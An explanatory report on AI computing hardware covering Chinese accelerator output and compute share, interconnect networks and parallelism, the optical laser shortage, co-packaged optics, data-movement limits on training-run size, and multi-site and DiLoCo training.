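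Huawei has had more success with inference. It worked with DeepSeek before the release of V4 in April 2026, and Huawei's whole range of large Ascend systems could run the model on release day. Tom's Hardware says DeepSeek's own service now runs on Ascend. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek generated most of its output on Western hardware. If both are right, DeepSeek moved most of its inference to Huawei within eight months. Neither account shows that DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascend chips.

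Number formats may explain part of the difference. Tom's Hardware reports that the 950PR is the only Chinese accelerator that supports 8-bit floating point, the format DeepSeek used to train V3. Epoch AI rates the 910C by its assumed speed on 8-bit integers, which are useful for inference. A developer who trains in 8-bit floating point on an H100 would have to use 16 bits on a 910C, and would get about 0.4 H100e from each chip instead of the 0.8 in Epoch AI's count.

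### China's output and share of world compute

Epoch AI also estimates output for Cambricon, a Beijing designer that uses SMIC's older N+2 process. Its main chip, the Siyuan 590, counts as 0.26 H100e. Epoch AI works out the number sold from Cambricon's annual report, while its figures for Huawei combine other analysts' estimates.

| Year | Huawei (H100e) | Cambricon (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 180,000 (range 130,000–240,000) | 6,500 |
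| 2025 | 530,000 (range 450,000–620,000) | 29,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 880,000 | at least 78,000, if it meets its target |

The Cambricon forecast uses the company's reported goal of up to 300,000 advanced chips and treats them all as Siyuan 590s. Some will be the newer Siyuan 690, which should be faster.

Huawei's 2025 total in H100 equivalents depends heavily on the mix of chips. Epoch AI follows SemiAnalysis and assumes about 600,000 910Cs and 200,000 910Bs. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each, equivalent to only about 390,000 H100s. The US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 Ascends is far lower than any other, perhaps because it counts only chips made entirely in China.

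Nvidia should produce about 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026, and Huawei less than 4% of that. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, compared with about 25% for Google, and the Chinese share had been falling.

The 5% excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. By one estimate, over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024. Even if all were H100s, 100,000 of them would add only half a percentage point to China's share of the world total, which is about 20 million H100e. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for rented capacity, which could be larger.

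China's share of total capacity probably fell again in 2026. If Nvidia supplied two-thirds of new capacity, as it did in late 2025, the world added about 35 million H100e. Huawei, Cambricon and roughly 100,000 licensed Nvidia chips added little more than 1 million, which would take China's share to just under 4%. Releasing the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would bring it back to nearly 5%.

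## How do chips in a cluster exchange data, and what limits the links?

Chips that train a model together must combine their results before any of them can start the next step, so a slow network leaves the whole cluster waiting. Two kinds of network carry this traffic. A scale-up network links a limited group of accelerators so fast that they work almost as one machine. A slower scale-out network joins many such groups into a cluster. Scale-up networks mostly use copper and are limited by how far it can carry a fast signal. Scale-out networks use light, and the lasers they need are in short supply.

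### Four ways to divide the work

In each training step, chips run a batch of text through the model and calculate, for each parameter, a number called a gradient that shows how the parameter should change. A single chip couldn't train a frontier model, because the model wouldn't fit in its memory and the run would take more than a century. Developers therefore split the work across many chips, combining four kinds of parallelism.

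| Kind | What each chip holds | What it sends | How often | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The model, or a share of it, and its own part of the text | Gradients | Once per step | Usually scale-out |
| Tensor | A slice of every matrix | Partial results | Several times per layer | Scale-up |
| Pipeline | A few consecutive layers | The output of its last layer | Once per small batch, in each direction | Scale-out |
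| Expert | Some of the model's experts | Tokens, and the experts' answers | Twice per layer, in each direction | Scale-up, if the group is big enough |

### Adding up the gradients

In data parallelism, each copy of the model works on different text and so gets different gradients. The copies have to average them, or they would drift apart and become separate models. The usual method is an all-reduce, which adds up the values from all the chips and gives every chip the total. In the ring version, *n* chips pass data around a circle, and each divides its gradients into *n* pieces:

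1. Every chip sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After *n* − 1 rounds, each chip has the finished total for one piece.
2. The chips pass these totals around the circle for another *n* − 1 rounds, until every chip has all of them.

Each chip therefore sends 2(*n* − 1) pieces, so

time ≈ 2(*n* − 1)/*n* × data ÷ bandwidth + 2(*n* − 1) × delay per round.

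With many chips, the first term is almost twice the data divided by the bandwidth. A model with 100 billion parameters has 200 gigabytes of gradients at two bytes per gradient. Exchanging them takes about 8 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s), the speed of a 400-gigabit network card. The exchange takes 0.8 seconds at 500 GB/s, slightly more than an H100's scale-up links can send.

The second term grows with the number of chips. If each round has a delay of 10 microseconds, the delays total 0.02 seconds for 1,000 chips and 2 seconds for 100,000. Communication libraries can avoid most of this delay by adding up the values in a tree instead of a ring, so that doubling the number of chips adds only a round or two. Switches can also add the values. NVIDIA builds circuits for this into its scale-up switches, so each chip sends its gradients once instead of almost twice.

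Eight seconds is far too long to spend exchanging gradients in each training step. With 16 million tokens per step, the 100-billion-parameter model needs about 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per step. If 10,000 chips each do 1,000 trillion useful operations a second, they finish computing in about one second and then spend eight on the exchange.

Developers avoid most of this wait by sharding, or splitting each copy of the model across many chips. If 128 chips share a copy, each has 1.6 gigabytes of gradients to exchange, which takes 0.06 seconds even at 50 GB/s. Developers can also overlap the exchange with the arithmetic. The chips calculate gradients from the last layer to the first, so they can send the last layers' gradients while still working on the earlier ones.

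### Why some traffic needs the fast network

When one copy of a model is sharded across several chips, the chips have to communicate while they calculate. In tensor parallelism, each chip computes only part of the result of a matrix multiplication, and the chips must add the parts together before they can continue.

Suppose eight chips share a layer with 3.2 billion parameters and process 8,192 tokens at a time, with each token represented by 16,384 two-byte numbers. The layer's forward pass requires 6.6 milliseconds of arithmetic and two all-reduces of 268 megabytes each. Together, the all-reduces take 1.9 milliseconds at 500 GB/s and 19 milliseconds at 50 GB/s, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting over the slower links. Overlapping communication with computation helps less here because the next calculation needs the result of the all-reduce.

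Pipeline parallelism needs much less bandwidth. If each stage has ten such layers, the chips do 66 milliseconds of arithmetic before they pass on 268 megabytes, which takes 5 milliseconds at 50 GB/s. The main cost is idle time, because the last stage has nothing to do until the first batch reaches it, and the first stage finishes early. With *p* stages and *m* small batches per step, the idle share is

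(*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1).

A pipeline with 16 stages and 64 small batches per step leaves each chip idle 19% of the time. Using more batches per step reduces this, as does giving each chip several separate groups of layers.

Expert parallelism is the most demanding of the four for many current models, because in mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, any chip may need to send tokens to any other. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon's Ergo, like DeepSeek-V3, sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that processes every token.

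If each token is represented by 8,000 two-byte numbers, sending it to eight experts and returning their answers moves 256 kilobytes per layer. A chip that handles 8,192 tokens at a time therefore sends about 2.1 gigabytes per layer, which takes 4 milliseconds at 500 GB/s and 42 milliseconds at 50 GB/s. With 600 million active parameters per layer, the arithmetic takes about 10 milliseconds.

The size of the scale-up group determines how much of this traffic can use the fast links. If a developer spreads the 256 experts over 64 chips in eight-chip servers, 56 of the 64 chips are outside any given server, so about 88% of the traffic has to use the scale-out network. A 72-chip group can hold all 64 chips, so all of the traffic can use the fast links.

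Large groups also make inference faster. When a service handles many users at once, its chips read almost all the experts' parameters each time they generate one token per user. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes, so each chip in a group of eight holds 84 gigabytes. At 8 terabytes per second (TB/s), reading them takes 10.5 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 95 tokens a second. In a group of 72, each chip reads 9.3 gigabytes in 1.2 milliseconds, which raises the limit to about 860 tokens a second, not counting communication time.

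### Switches or a torus

Nvidia connects the GPUs in each scale-up group through switches, using links called NVLink. Every GPU in an NVL72 rack is linked to all the switches, so it can send data to any other GPU at full speed. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that the Rubin version has nine switch trays with a total bandwidth of 260 TB/s. Technicians can replace a tray while the rack is running. The sixth generation of NVLink has twice the bandwidth of Blackwell's links and four times that of Hopper's.

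Each of Google's training TPUs connects directly, without a switch, to six others in a three-dimensional grid. Links between opposite edges make the grid a torus. Messages to more distant chips have to pass through the ones in between. A torus is cheap to extend to thousands of chips, and it suits all-reduces, which can run around a ring with each chip sending data only to its neighbours.

Optical circuit switches join blocks of TPUs into the full torus. They use tiny mirrors to direct light from one fibre to another without converting it into an electrical signal. The mirrors are too slow to route individual messages, so Google sets them for a whole job. Google can create a group of TPUs of any size or shape, and when a chip fails, it can bring in a spare and restart the job from a saved copy (as ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* describes).

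The table compares the main designs. Bandwidth is the total for both directions, assuming that Google and AMD count it the same way as Nvidia.

| System | Topology | Chips per group | Bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | Switches | 72 | 1.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin NVL72 | Switches | 72 | 3.6 TB/s |
| Google TPU 8t | Torus | 9,600 | 2.4 TB/s |
| Google TPU 8i | Boardfly | Up to 1,152 | 2.4 TB/s |
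| Amazon Trainium3 | Switches | 144 | – |
| Amazon Trainium4 (planned for 2027) | – | Up to 1,152 | Twice Trainium3's |
| AMD Helios | Ethernet switches | 72 | 3.6 TB/s |

xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* gives a bandwidth of 19.2 terabits per second (Tb/s) for each of Google's two TPU v8 chips, double the TPU v7's. That is two-thirds of Rubin's bandwidth per chip, but Google's groups are up to 133 times as large.

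These figures overstate how well the torus works for mixture-of-experts models. In a grid of 4 by 4 by 4 chips, a message to a random chip takes three hops on average and uses capacity on every link it crosses. If every chip sends data to every other, each one gets at most a third of its nominal bandwidth, or 0.8 TB/s, compared with 3.6 TB/s for a Rubin GPU. In a grid of 8 by 8 by 16, a message takes eight hops on average and each chip gets at most 0.3 TB/s.

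Google gave its inference chip a different topology for this reason. In a 1,024-chip torus with rings of 8, 8 and 16 chips, the most distant chips are 16 hops apart, half of each ring added together (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). The inference chip's topology, Boardfly, puts four chips on a board, connects eight boards with copper to form a group, and joins 36 groups through optical circuit switches, so any two chips are at most seven hops apart. Google says this reduces delays by up to 50% in communication-heavy work. Google kept the torus for training, so developers who train mixture-of-experts models on TPU 8t still have to plan where each expert goes.

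Large scale-up groups also reduce the load on the scale-out network. NVIDIA says each Rubin GPU has 1.6 Tb/s of scale-out bandwidth, a ninth of its NVLink bandwidth in one direction. Google's scale-out network, Virgo, connects 134,000 TPU 8t chips and can carry 47,000 Tb/s between one half of them and the other. That is either 0.7 or 0.35 Tb/s per chip, depending on whether Google's figure counts one direction or both. Google can manage with less because chips in the same 9,600-chip group do much of the adding among themselves before sending data outside the group.

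Amazon connected its Trainium2 chips in a torus, but moved towards Nvidia's approach with Trainium3 by using switches. Trainium4 will double the bandwidth of NeuronLink, Amazon's own link between chips, and connect up to 1,152 chips, according to 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026).

### Open standards and Nvidia's links

AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others have developed UALink, an open alternative to NVLink that should let buyers combine chips and switches from different makers. Its first specification, from April 2025, allows up to 1,024 accelerators in a group. A scale-up link has to let one chip read and write another's memory directly, often in very small pieces. Ordinary Ethernet adds a lot of overhead to small messages, and it handles lost data by resending it, which causes delays. But several companies already make fast Ethernet switches, and Broadcom and others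 are adapting Ethernet for scale-up. AMD's Helios carries UALink messages over Ethernet switches.

Nvidia also lets rivals use its links. With NVLink Fusion, another company can build NVLink into its own accelerator or CPU and use Nvidia's switches and rack design. This would spare the company years of work on interconnects, where AMD has had so much trouble with cables and signal strength.

Adopting NVLink makes a rival dependent on Nvidia. The rival pays Nvidia for part of every rack, and its accelerators are delayed if Nvidia runs short of switches. Nvidia also has to split its N3 wafers between those switches and its own GPUs. An accelerator that uses Nvidia's links could still add to the supply of computing power, but it wouldn't give buyers a fully independent alternative.

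HeadTopics reports that Amazon's Trainium4 will use both UALink and NVLink Fusion, while 凤凰网 mentions only NeuronLink. Both reports could be right if some versions of the system use Amazon's links and others use Nvidia's.

### Why clusters need light

Copper carries signals well over short distances, but faster signals lose more of their energy in the wire and blur. 聯合新聞網's *AI運算再快也怕「塞車」 解析破局關鍵CPO共同封裝光學* quotes Liu Chien-nan, who heads Taiwan's national semiconductor research centre, as saying that stronger signals would make up for this but use an enormous amount of power and overheat the chip. At current speeds, a passive copper cable reaches only a metre or two. That is one reason Nvidia's scale-up groups fit in one rack, and why Huawei, which spreads its groups across 16 racks, uses optical links.

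Longer links need an optical transceiver at each end. In the sending module, a laser produces steady light and a modulator switches it on and off, or between several levels of brightness. In the receiving module, a detector turns the light back into an electrical signal. Most modules also have a digital signal processor, a chip that corrects distortion from the copper and the fibre. Chiam and colleagues say that Rubin's faster network requires the first signal processors made on 3-nanometre processes, so transceivers now also add to demand for N3.

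A large cluster needs more transceivers than accelerators. In a network with two layers of switches, data from a GPU crosses one link to the first layer and another to the second. Each optical link needs a transceiver at both ends, so a Rubin GPU at full bandwidth needs the equivalent of four 1.6-terabit transceivers. Copper can replace some of them where the first switch is close enough. Amazon's weekly additions suggest an even higher ratio. In a typical week of 2026, it installed tens of thousands of accelerators and hundreds of thousands of optical components, 凤凰网 reports, although some of the optical components would have gone to ordinary servers.

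### The laser shortage

Silicon can guide and modulate light but can't produce it efficiently, so the lasers need another material, usually indium phosphide. Manufacturers still make most of these lasers on wafers 2 to 4 inches across, according to 许 in *InP短缺将比内存更严峻”！Lumentum、SemiAnalysis警告*. Silicon wafers are 12 inches across, with nine times the area of a 4-inch wafer.

Two American companies, Lumentum and Coherent, have most of the world's indium phosphide capacity, and Nvidia has invested $2 billion in each (James (2026), in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*). In July 2026, Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said the company was shipping over 30% less than its customers wanted and the gap had grown since the previous quarter. He expected the shortage to become worse than the memory shortage.

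By October, Lumentum had sold all its output of optical parts through early 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *LITE, COHR, AAOI, POET Rise Overnight*. Hurlston, its chief executive, expected a 30% shortfall in some products through 2028 and said new capacity takes three to five years to build. He has reasons to talk up demand, and customers may be ordering more than they need, as they seem to do with TSMC. But customers are also making long-term commitments to share the cost of new factories, which suggests they expect the shortage to last.

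Reports from elsewhere in the supply chain are consistent with this. *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* (Liu, 2026) described a severe shortage of the indium phosphide wafers themselves in August, even though China had eased some export controls on them. Supply was still tight in late November, according to *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026).

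New capacity is coming, but slowly. Manufacturers are moving to 4- and 6-inch wafers (Han, *InP substrates emerge as strategic asset*, 2026), and a 6-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 4-inch one. The Dutch company SMART Photonics is helping to build a 6-inch factory in Eindhoven that should deliver its first customer batches in 2028. Its chief executive told a conference in November that laser volumes should grow by about 50% a year and that supply was holding them back (IO+, *AI is photonics' killer app. Can chipmakers keep up?*, 2026).

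The total computing power of newly sold AI chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the supply of lasers grows by only 50% a year, each laser will have to support 1.7 times as much computing power as the year before. Faster signals can meet some of that need, since one laser carrying 200 gigabits per second replaces two carrying 100.

Trade restrictions could worsen the shortage. Ekonomim's *Dev teknoloji şirketleri sırada bekliyor* reports that the United States may ban new models of Chinese transceivers, and that Lumentum and its competitors might not be able to replace the output of companies such as Innolight.

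A shortage of lasers limits how many accelerators a developer can connect at full bandwidth. It doesn't stop anyone from making accelerators or running inference inside a single rack. A developer with too few transceivers could use slower ones or install fewer links between distant parts of the cluster, but training would take somewhat longer.

### Moving the optics next to the switch

A transceiver normally plugs into the front of a switch, so the electrical signal has to cross the circuit board to reach it. Co-packaged optics replaces this plug-in module with an optical engine on the same substrate as the switch chip. The engine is a small unit that converts between electrical signals and light. The electrical signal travels a much shorter distance, so it needs less power and no extra chips to restore it. The lasers stay outside the package, where they are cooler and technicians can replace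 them.

Nvidia claims that its co-packaged switches use 3.5 times less power for the optical links, need a quarter as many lasers per port and are ten times as resilient. The cloud company Lambda has connected 10,000 GPUs with them and reports up to five times the energy efficiency and up to 15 times the reliability (ServerNews' *Lambda развернула CPO-коммутаторы NVIDIA Quantum-X*). The optical parts ran at a median of 36°C, compared with 51°C for plug-in modules. These figures come from the seller and a customer, and the "up to" figures are best cases.

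Even if the claims about co-packaged optics are right, the saving is small relative to the whole cluster's power. Three of the four transceivers per GPU are at switches, where co-packaged optics can replace them. If each draws 30 watts, cutting that by a factor of 3.5 saves 64 watts per GPU, about 3% of the 2,000 watts of data-centre power that a current accelerator needs. Using fewer lasers may matter more while lasers are scarce, but co-packaged optics needs more powerful ones, which are harder to make.

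Heat and repairs are the main technical problems with co-packaged optics. A switch chip gets very hot, and small temperature changes shift the light's wavelength and alter how it travels through the optics. A faulty plug-in module takes a minute to replace, while a faulty optical engine can put several ports of an expensive switch out of use. Lambda's engines can be removed on site, but not every design allows this. *CPO nears mass production* (Tu, 2026) also lists precise fibre alignment and manufacturing yield as obstacles. If a package has 16 optical engines and each has a 98% chance of working, only 72% of packages work without repair.

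Co-packaged optics also needs some of the same packaging capacity as accelerators. TSMC makes each optical engine by stacking an electronic chip on an optical one. SPIL, an ASE subsidiary that also takes overflow CoWoS work, packages and tests Nvidia's engines. In July, TrendForce named engine yields, silicon photonics capacity and advanced packaging as possible limits on growth, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*.

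Co-packaged switches should add little demand for packaging at first. Nvidia's largest co-packaged Ethernet switch has 512 ports of 800 gigabits per second. In a two-layer network at full bandwidth, one such switch serves about 85 Rubin GPUs. Even if each switch needs four large packages, that is one package for every 21 GPUs.

### If scale-up links move to light

Optical scale-up links would let Nvidia connect more chips than fit in one rack without losing speed. Nvidia plans to raise scale-up bandwidth from about 130 TB/s per rack with Blackwell to more than 1,000 TB/s with Feynman, according to Chen (2026), *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*.

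Demand for optical parts would then rise steeply. Counting both ends of every link, a Rubin GPU in a two-layer scale-out network uses 6.4 Tb/s of optical capacity. Carrying its NVLink traffic optically through one layer of switches would add 28.8 Tb/s, making the total 5.5 times as high. Nick Harris, chief executive of the optical start-up Lightmatter, expects scale-up networks to need 10 to 100 times as much fibre as scale-out networks, and says fibre and lasers are the two bottlenecks (聯合新聞網's *Lightmatter攜台廠OCP秀200Tbps交換器 CPO拚2029年大出貨*).

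Most of these products are still at an early stage. Ayar Labs and MediaTek announced in December 2026 that they had finished designing a set of optical engines for scale-up links and sent the designs for manufacture, but customers had not yet received any engines to test (Business News This Week's *Ayar Labs and MediaTek Collaborate on Optical Technology*). Lightmatter expects its co-packaged products to reach very large volumes in 2029. A laser factory that takes three to five years to build would need to have been started by 2026 to be ready by then.

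## How large can one training run be before communication stops it?

Communication between chips doesn't yet limit the size of the largest training runs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that a three-month run would waste a growing share of its chips' time above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Above 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, they found, no number of chips could finish the run in three months. The largest known run, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, about a fortieth of the lower of the two thresholds.

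That comparison may be out of date. Laboratories rarely publish how much compute they used to train their newest models, and Epoch AI labels some of its estimates speculative, including 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run of late 2026 would use around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and runs would reach the lower limit in late 2027.

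### How splitting the work lowers utilisation

A matrix multiplication is like a cube, with the arithmetic as its volume and the data as its surface area. Halving every side gives eight smaller jobs, each with an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data, so a chip doing one of them moves twice as much data per operation. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 needs blocks about 900 numbers wide to avoid waiting for its own memory. Links between servers are much slower than memory, so an eight-GPU H100 server needs a block of parameters about 26,000 numbers wide to avoid waiting for the network.

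A bigger run needs more chips to finish in three months. The model's matrices and batches grow more slowly than the number of chips, so each chip gets a smaller piece. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated the possible combinations of data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism and chose the fastest for each run. They set the limit where utilisation fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the limit was 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP on Nvidia's older A100 and 2 × 10²⁸ on the H100. The H100's limit is lower because its arithmetic speed improved more than its bandwidth.

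Extra chips still help beyond this point, but each adds less. If utilisation falls with the cube root of the number of chips, as the paper suggests it might, eight times as many chips do four times as much work.

The simulation assumes 20 training tokens per parameter and lets the batch size and the number of layers grow slowly as models get larger. A simpler formula in the paper, which fixes the batch size at 4 million tokens and the number of layers at 100, also gives 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the H100. Both versions assume that no chip fails, which makes the limits too high. The assumed batch sizes may make them too low, because DeepSeek-V3, a far smaller run, used batches of up to 63 million tokens.

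### The latency wall

More bandwidth can't shorten a training step indefinitely, because the layers have to run in order and each one involves a short delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count two matrix multiplications per layer on the way forward and two on the way back, so

minimum step time = 4 × layers × delay per multiplication.

They measured a delay of 4.5 microseconds on an A100 for even the smallest multiplications, and doubled it to allow for the network. With 100 layers, a step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. The largest possible run follows from that:

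steps ≤ run time ÷ minimum step time

tokens = steps × batch size

parameters = tokens ÷ 20

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 0.3 × tokens².

A 90-day run has time for 2.2 billion steps of 3.6 milliseconds each. At 4 million tokens per step, it could train a 430-trillion-parameter model on 8,600 trillion tokens, which would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Large runs usually spend much longer on each step. An illustrative 90-day run with 2-second steps and batches of 50 million tokens completes 3.9 million steps and processes 194 trillion tokens. A model sized to match that much data has 9.7 trillion parameters, and training it takes 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 23 times as much as Grok 4. Doubling the batch doubles the tokens and the parameters, so it quadruples the compute. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

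| Case | Tokens (trillions) | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, 2-second steps, 50-million-token batches | 194 | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Batches of 100 million tokens | 389 | 4.5 × 10²⁸ |
| 180 days | 389 | 4.5 × 10²⁸ |
| 1-second steps | 389 | 4.5 × 10²⁸ |
| 500 tokens per parameter | 194 | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |

The last row matters because developers often train smaller models on more text than is optimal for training, to make inference cheaper. At 500 tokens per parameter, the schedule that allowed 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP can't fit even a run the size of Grok 4's. A developer who trains this way needs larger batches or shorter steps.

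Longer runs would also help, but training runs rarely exceed six months because the hardware and methods become obsolete, as Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI thinks runs could stop getting longer around 2027.

### How far can batches grow?

A gradient calculated from one batch is only an estimate of the best direction in which to change the model. A larger batch gives a better estimate, until the estimate is so good that more text barely improves it. Researchers call the point where the returns fall off the critical batch size. *Power Lines* (2025) defines it as the smallest number of tokens that could reach a given quality, divided by the smallest number of steps that could. In the usual model,

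tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch ÷ critical batch)

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch ÷ batch).

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. Quadrupling the batch from there cuts the steps by 37.5% but requires 2.5 times as many tokens, and so 2.5 times as much computation.

The critical size grows with the amount of training data. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) found that it rose as models and their datasets grew together. When the researchers varied model size alone, it hardly changed. *Power Lines* also found that it grows as a power of the number of training tokens, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. One fit, from a model with 302 million parameters, is

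critical batch = 22.91 × tokens^0.47.

Epoch AI quotes the same fit with 17.75 in place of 22.91. For 194 trillion tokens, 22.91 gives a critical batch size of about 120 million tokens and 17.75 gives about 90 million, so the 50-million-token batch in the example is well below the critical size. If the developer raised the batch to the critical size and increased the number of training tokens with it, 2-second steps would allow a run of 1 × 10²⁹ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Large batches need extra tokens, which would use some of that compute, so the model would be worse than one would expect from the total.

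Faster batch growth also eases the bandwidth problem, because each chip gets a larger piece of work. With this fit, Epoch AI estimates that utilisation falls at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. An even steeper relationship, from DeepSeek's early research, would raise that point to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. All of these estimates extrapolate from much smaller models. Because compute grows with the square of the batch size, a threefold error in batch size becomes a ninefold error in the limit.

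### Changing the model or the network

Halving a model's depth also quadruples the latency limit, because a shallower model has fewer layers to run in order. Developers usually add layers as models grow, and in the paper's baseline this roughly cancels the benefit of larger batches. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much quality a wide, shallow model loses, so it's hard to tell whether developers could reduce depth without making models much worse.

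The effect of sparsity (using mixture-of-experts models) on the limit is less certain. Splitting a batch among experts leaves each with fewer tokens and smaller matrices. In the simplified formula, sparsity raises the limit only if the batch can grow faster than the square root of the sparsity. The full simulation gives sparse models a higher limit on H100s, but it assumes each token goes to only one expert. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight, which requires more communication.

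The simulation also covered several hypothetical improvements to an H100 cluster. In the "low latency" case, every delay is ten times shorter, which the paper treats as close to the best current technology could achieve.

| Network | Dense limit (FLOP) | Sparse limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard H100 servers | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Low latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
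| NVLink between all chips and low latency | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

Nvidia has since moved part of the way towards the third row, by expanding its scale-up groups from 8 GPUs to 72. The paper's simplified formula gives a rough idea of how much this helps. While bandwidth is the constraint, the limit is proportional to

(W² × M ÷ A²)²,

where W is the bandwidth of a group's links to other groups, M its memory bandwidth and A its arithmetic speed. Compared with an eight-GPU H100 server, a 72-GPU Rubin rack has about 36 times the outside bandwidth, 59 times the memory bandwidth and 79 times the arithmetic speed. The formula then gives a limit about 150 times as high, or 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is probably too optimistic, because delays start to reduce utilisation earlier. Even with NVLink between all chips, the simulated H100 cluster stopped scaling well at 4 × 10²⁹.

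### Training across several sites

A developer that can't get enough electricity at one site may want to spread a training run over several. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across multiple buildings, which Epoch AI thinks were close together, and Epoch AI says Google DeepMind has also trained models across more than one campus. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of a single-company run coordinated across many sites. NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft is planning a network for training across distant regions.

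Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a much larger hypothetical run across 23 data centres in the eastern United States, which together draw 10 gigawatts and are connected by a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre. In about 100 days, they would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. The run would take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times as much as training Grok 4.

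The sites use data parallelism, so they exchange gradients once per batch. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run has 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. The gradients total about 1.15 petabits, which take 190 milliseconds to send at 6 petabits per second. Light takes another 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. Even if the chips sat idle during the exchange, it would add less than 5% to the training time.

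Distance therefore matters less than it may seem, at least when steps last several seconds. But the result depends on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from published research. The fit given earlier implies a critical batch of about 360 million tokens for the same dataset. At that size, steps would last 1.5 seconds, and the exchange would add about 14% to each step. Epoch AI also assumes that communication within each site doesn't limit the run, although the run is larger than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's original limit.

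The links would be a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates $410 million for the fibre and switches, compared with about $240 billion for buildings and servers. That estimate doesn't appear to include long-distance transceivers. With 800-gigabit channels, the ring would need about 345,000 of them, which would add $3.5 billion, or 1.4% of the total, assuming $10,000 each. Permits for fibre across many states, extra points of failure and more complicated software may be bigger obstacles. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single campuses until they need around 10 gigawatts.

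### Synchronising less often

Epoch AI's 23 sites exchange gradients after every step. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", lets each site work alone for many steps:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters and trains on its own text for, say, 100 steps.
2. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved.
3. The sites average these changes and apply the average to the shared model, with some momentum from earlier rounds.
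4. All sites load the new parameters and start again.

Exchanging data every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic by a factor of 100. A later version sends the model in fragments, which also spreads the traffic over time. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, adds a central program that combines results from whichever sites are ready. A slow or broken site no longer stops the others, and it picks up the shared parameters when it returns.

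*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports tests in which eight groups of chips trained dense models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters about as well as ordinary training did. The 5-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. The paper also reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation over the same kind of connection.

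The method also reduces the time lost to failures. Google simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year. Training on eight separate groups of chips spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can continue without the failed chips. The 58% figure is a fairer comparison than the 27% Douillard gives for ordinary training, which assumes the whole cluster stops after each failure, because Google's training software could already avoid that.

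Synchronising too rarely can make the model worse. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) tested a small language model on two machines and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity rose from 34.1 with ordinary training to 35.4 when the machines synchronised every 128 steps and 36.4 when they synchronised every 512. With four machines, synchronising every 128 steps gave slightly better results than ordinary training, so some of these differences may be due to chance. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that most research compares perplexity and rarely checks how well the models perform after fine-tuning. Google says its decoupled version doesn't harm later training.

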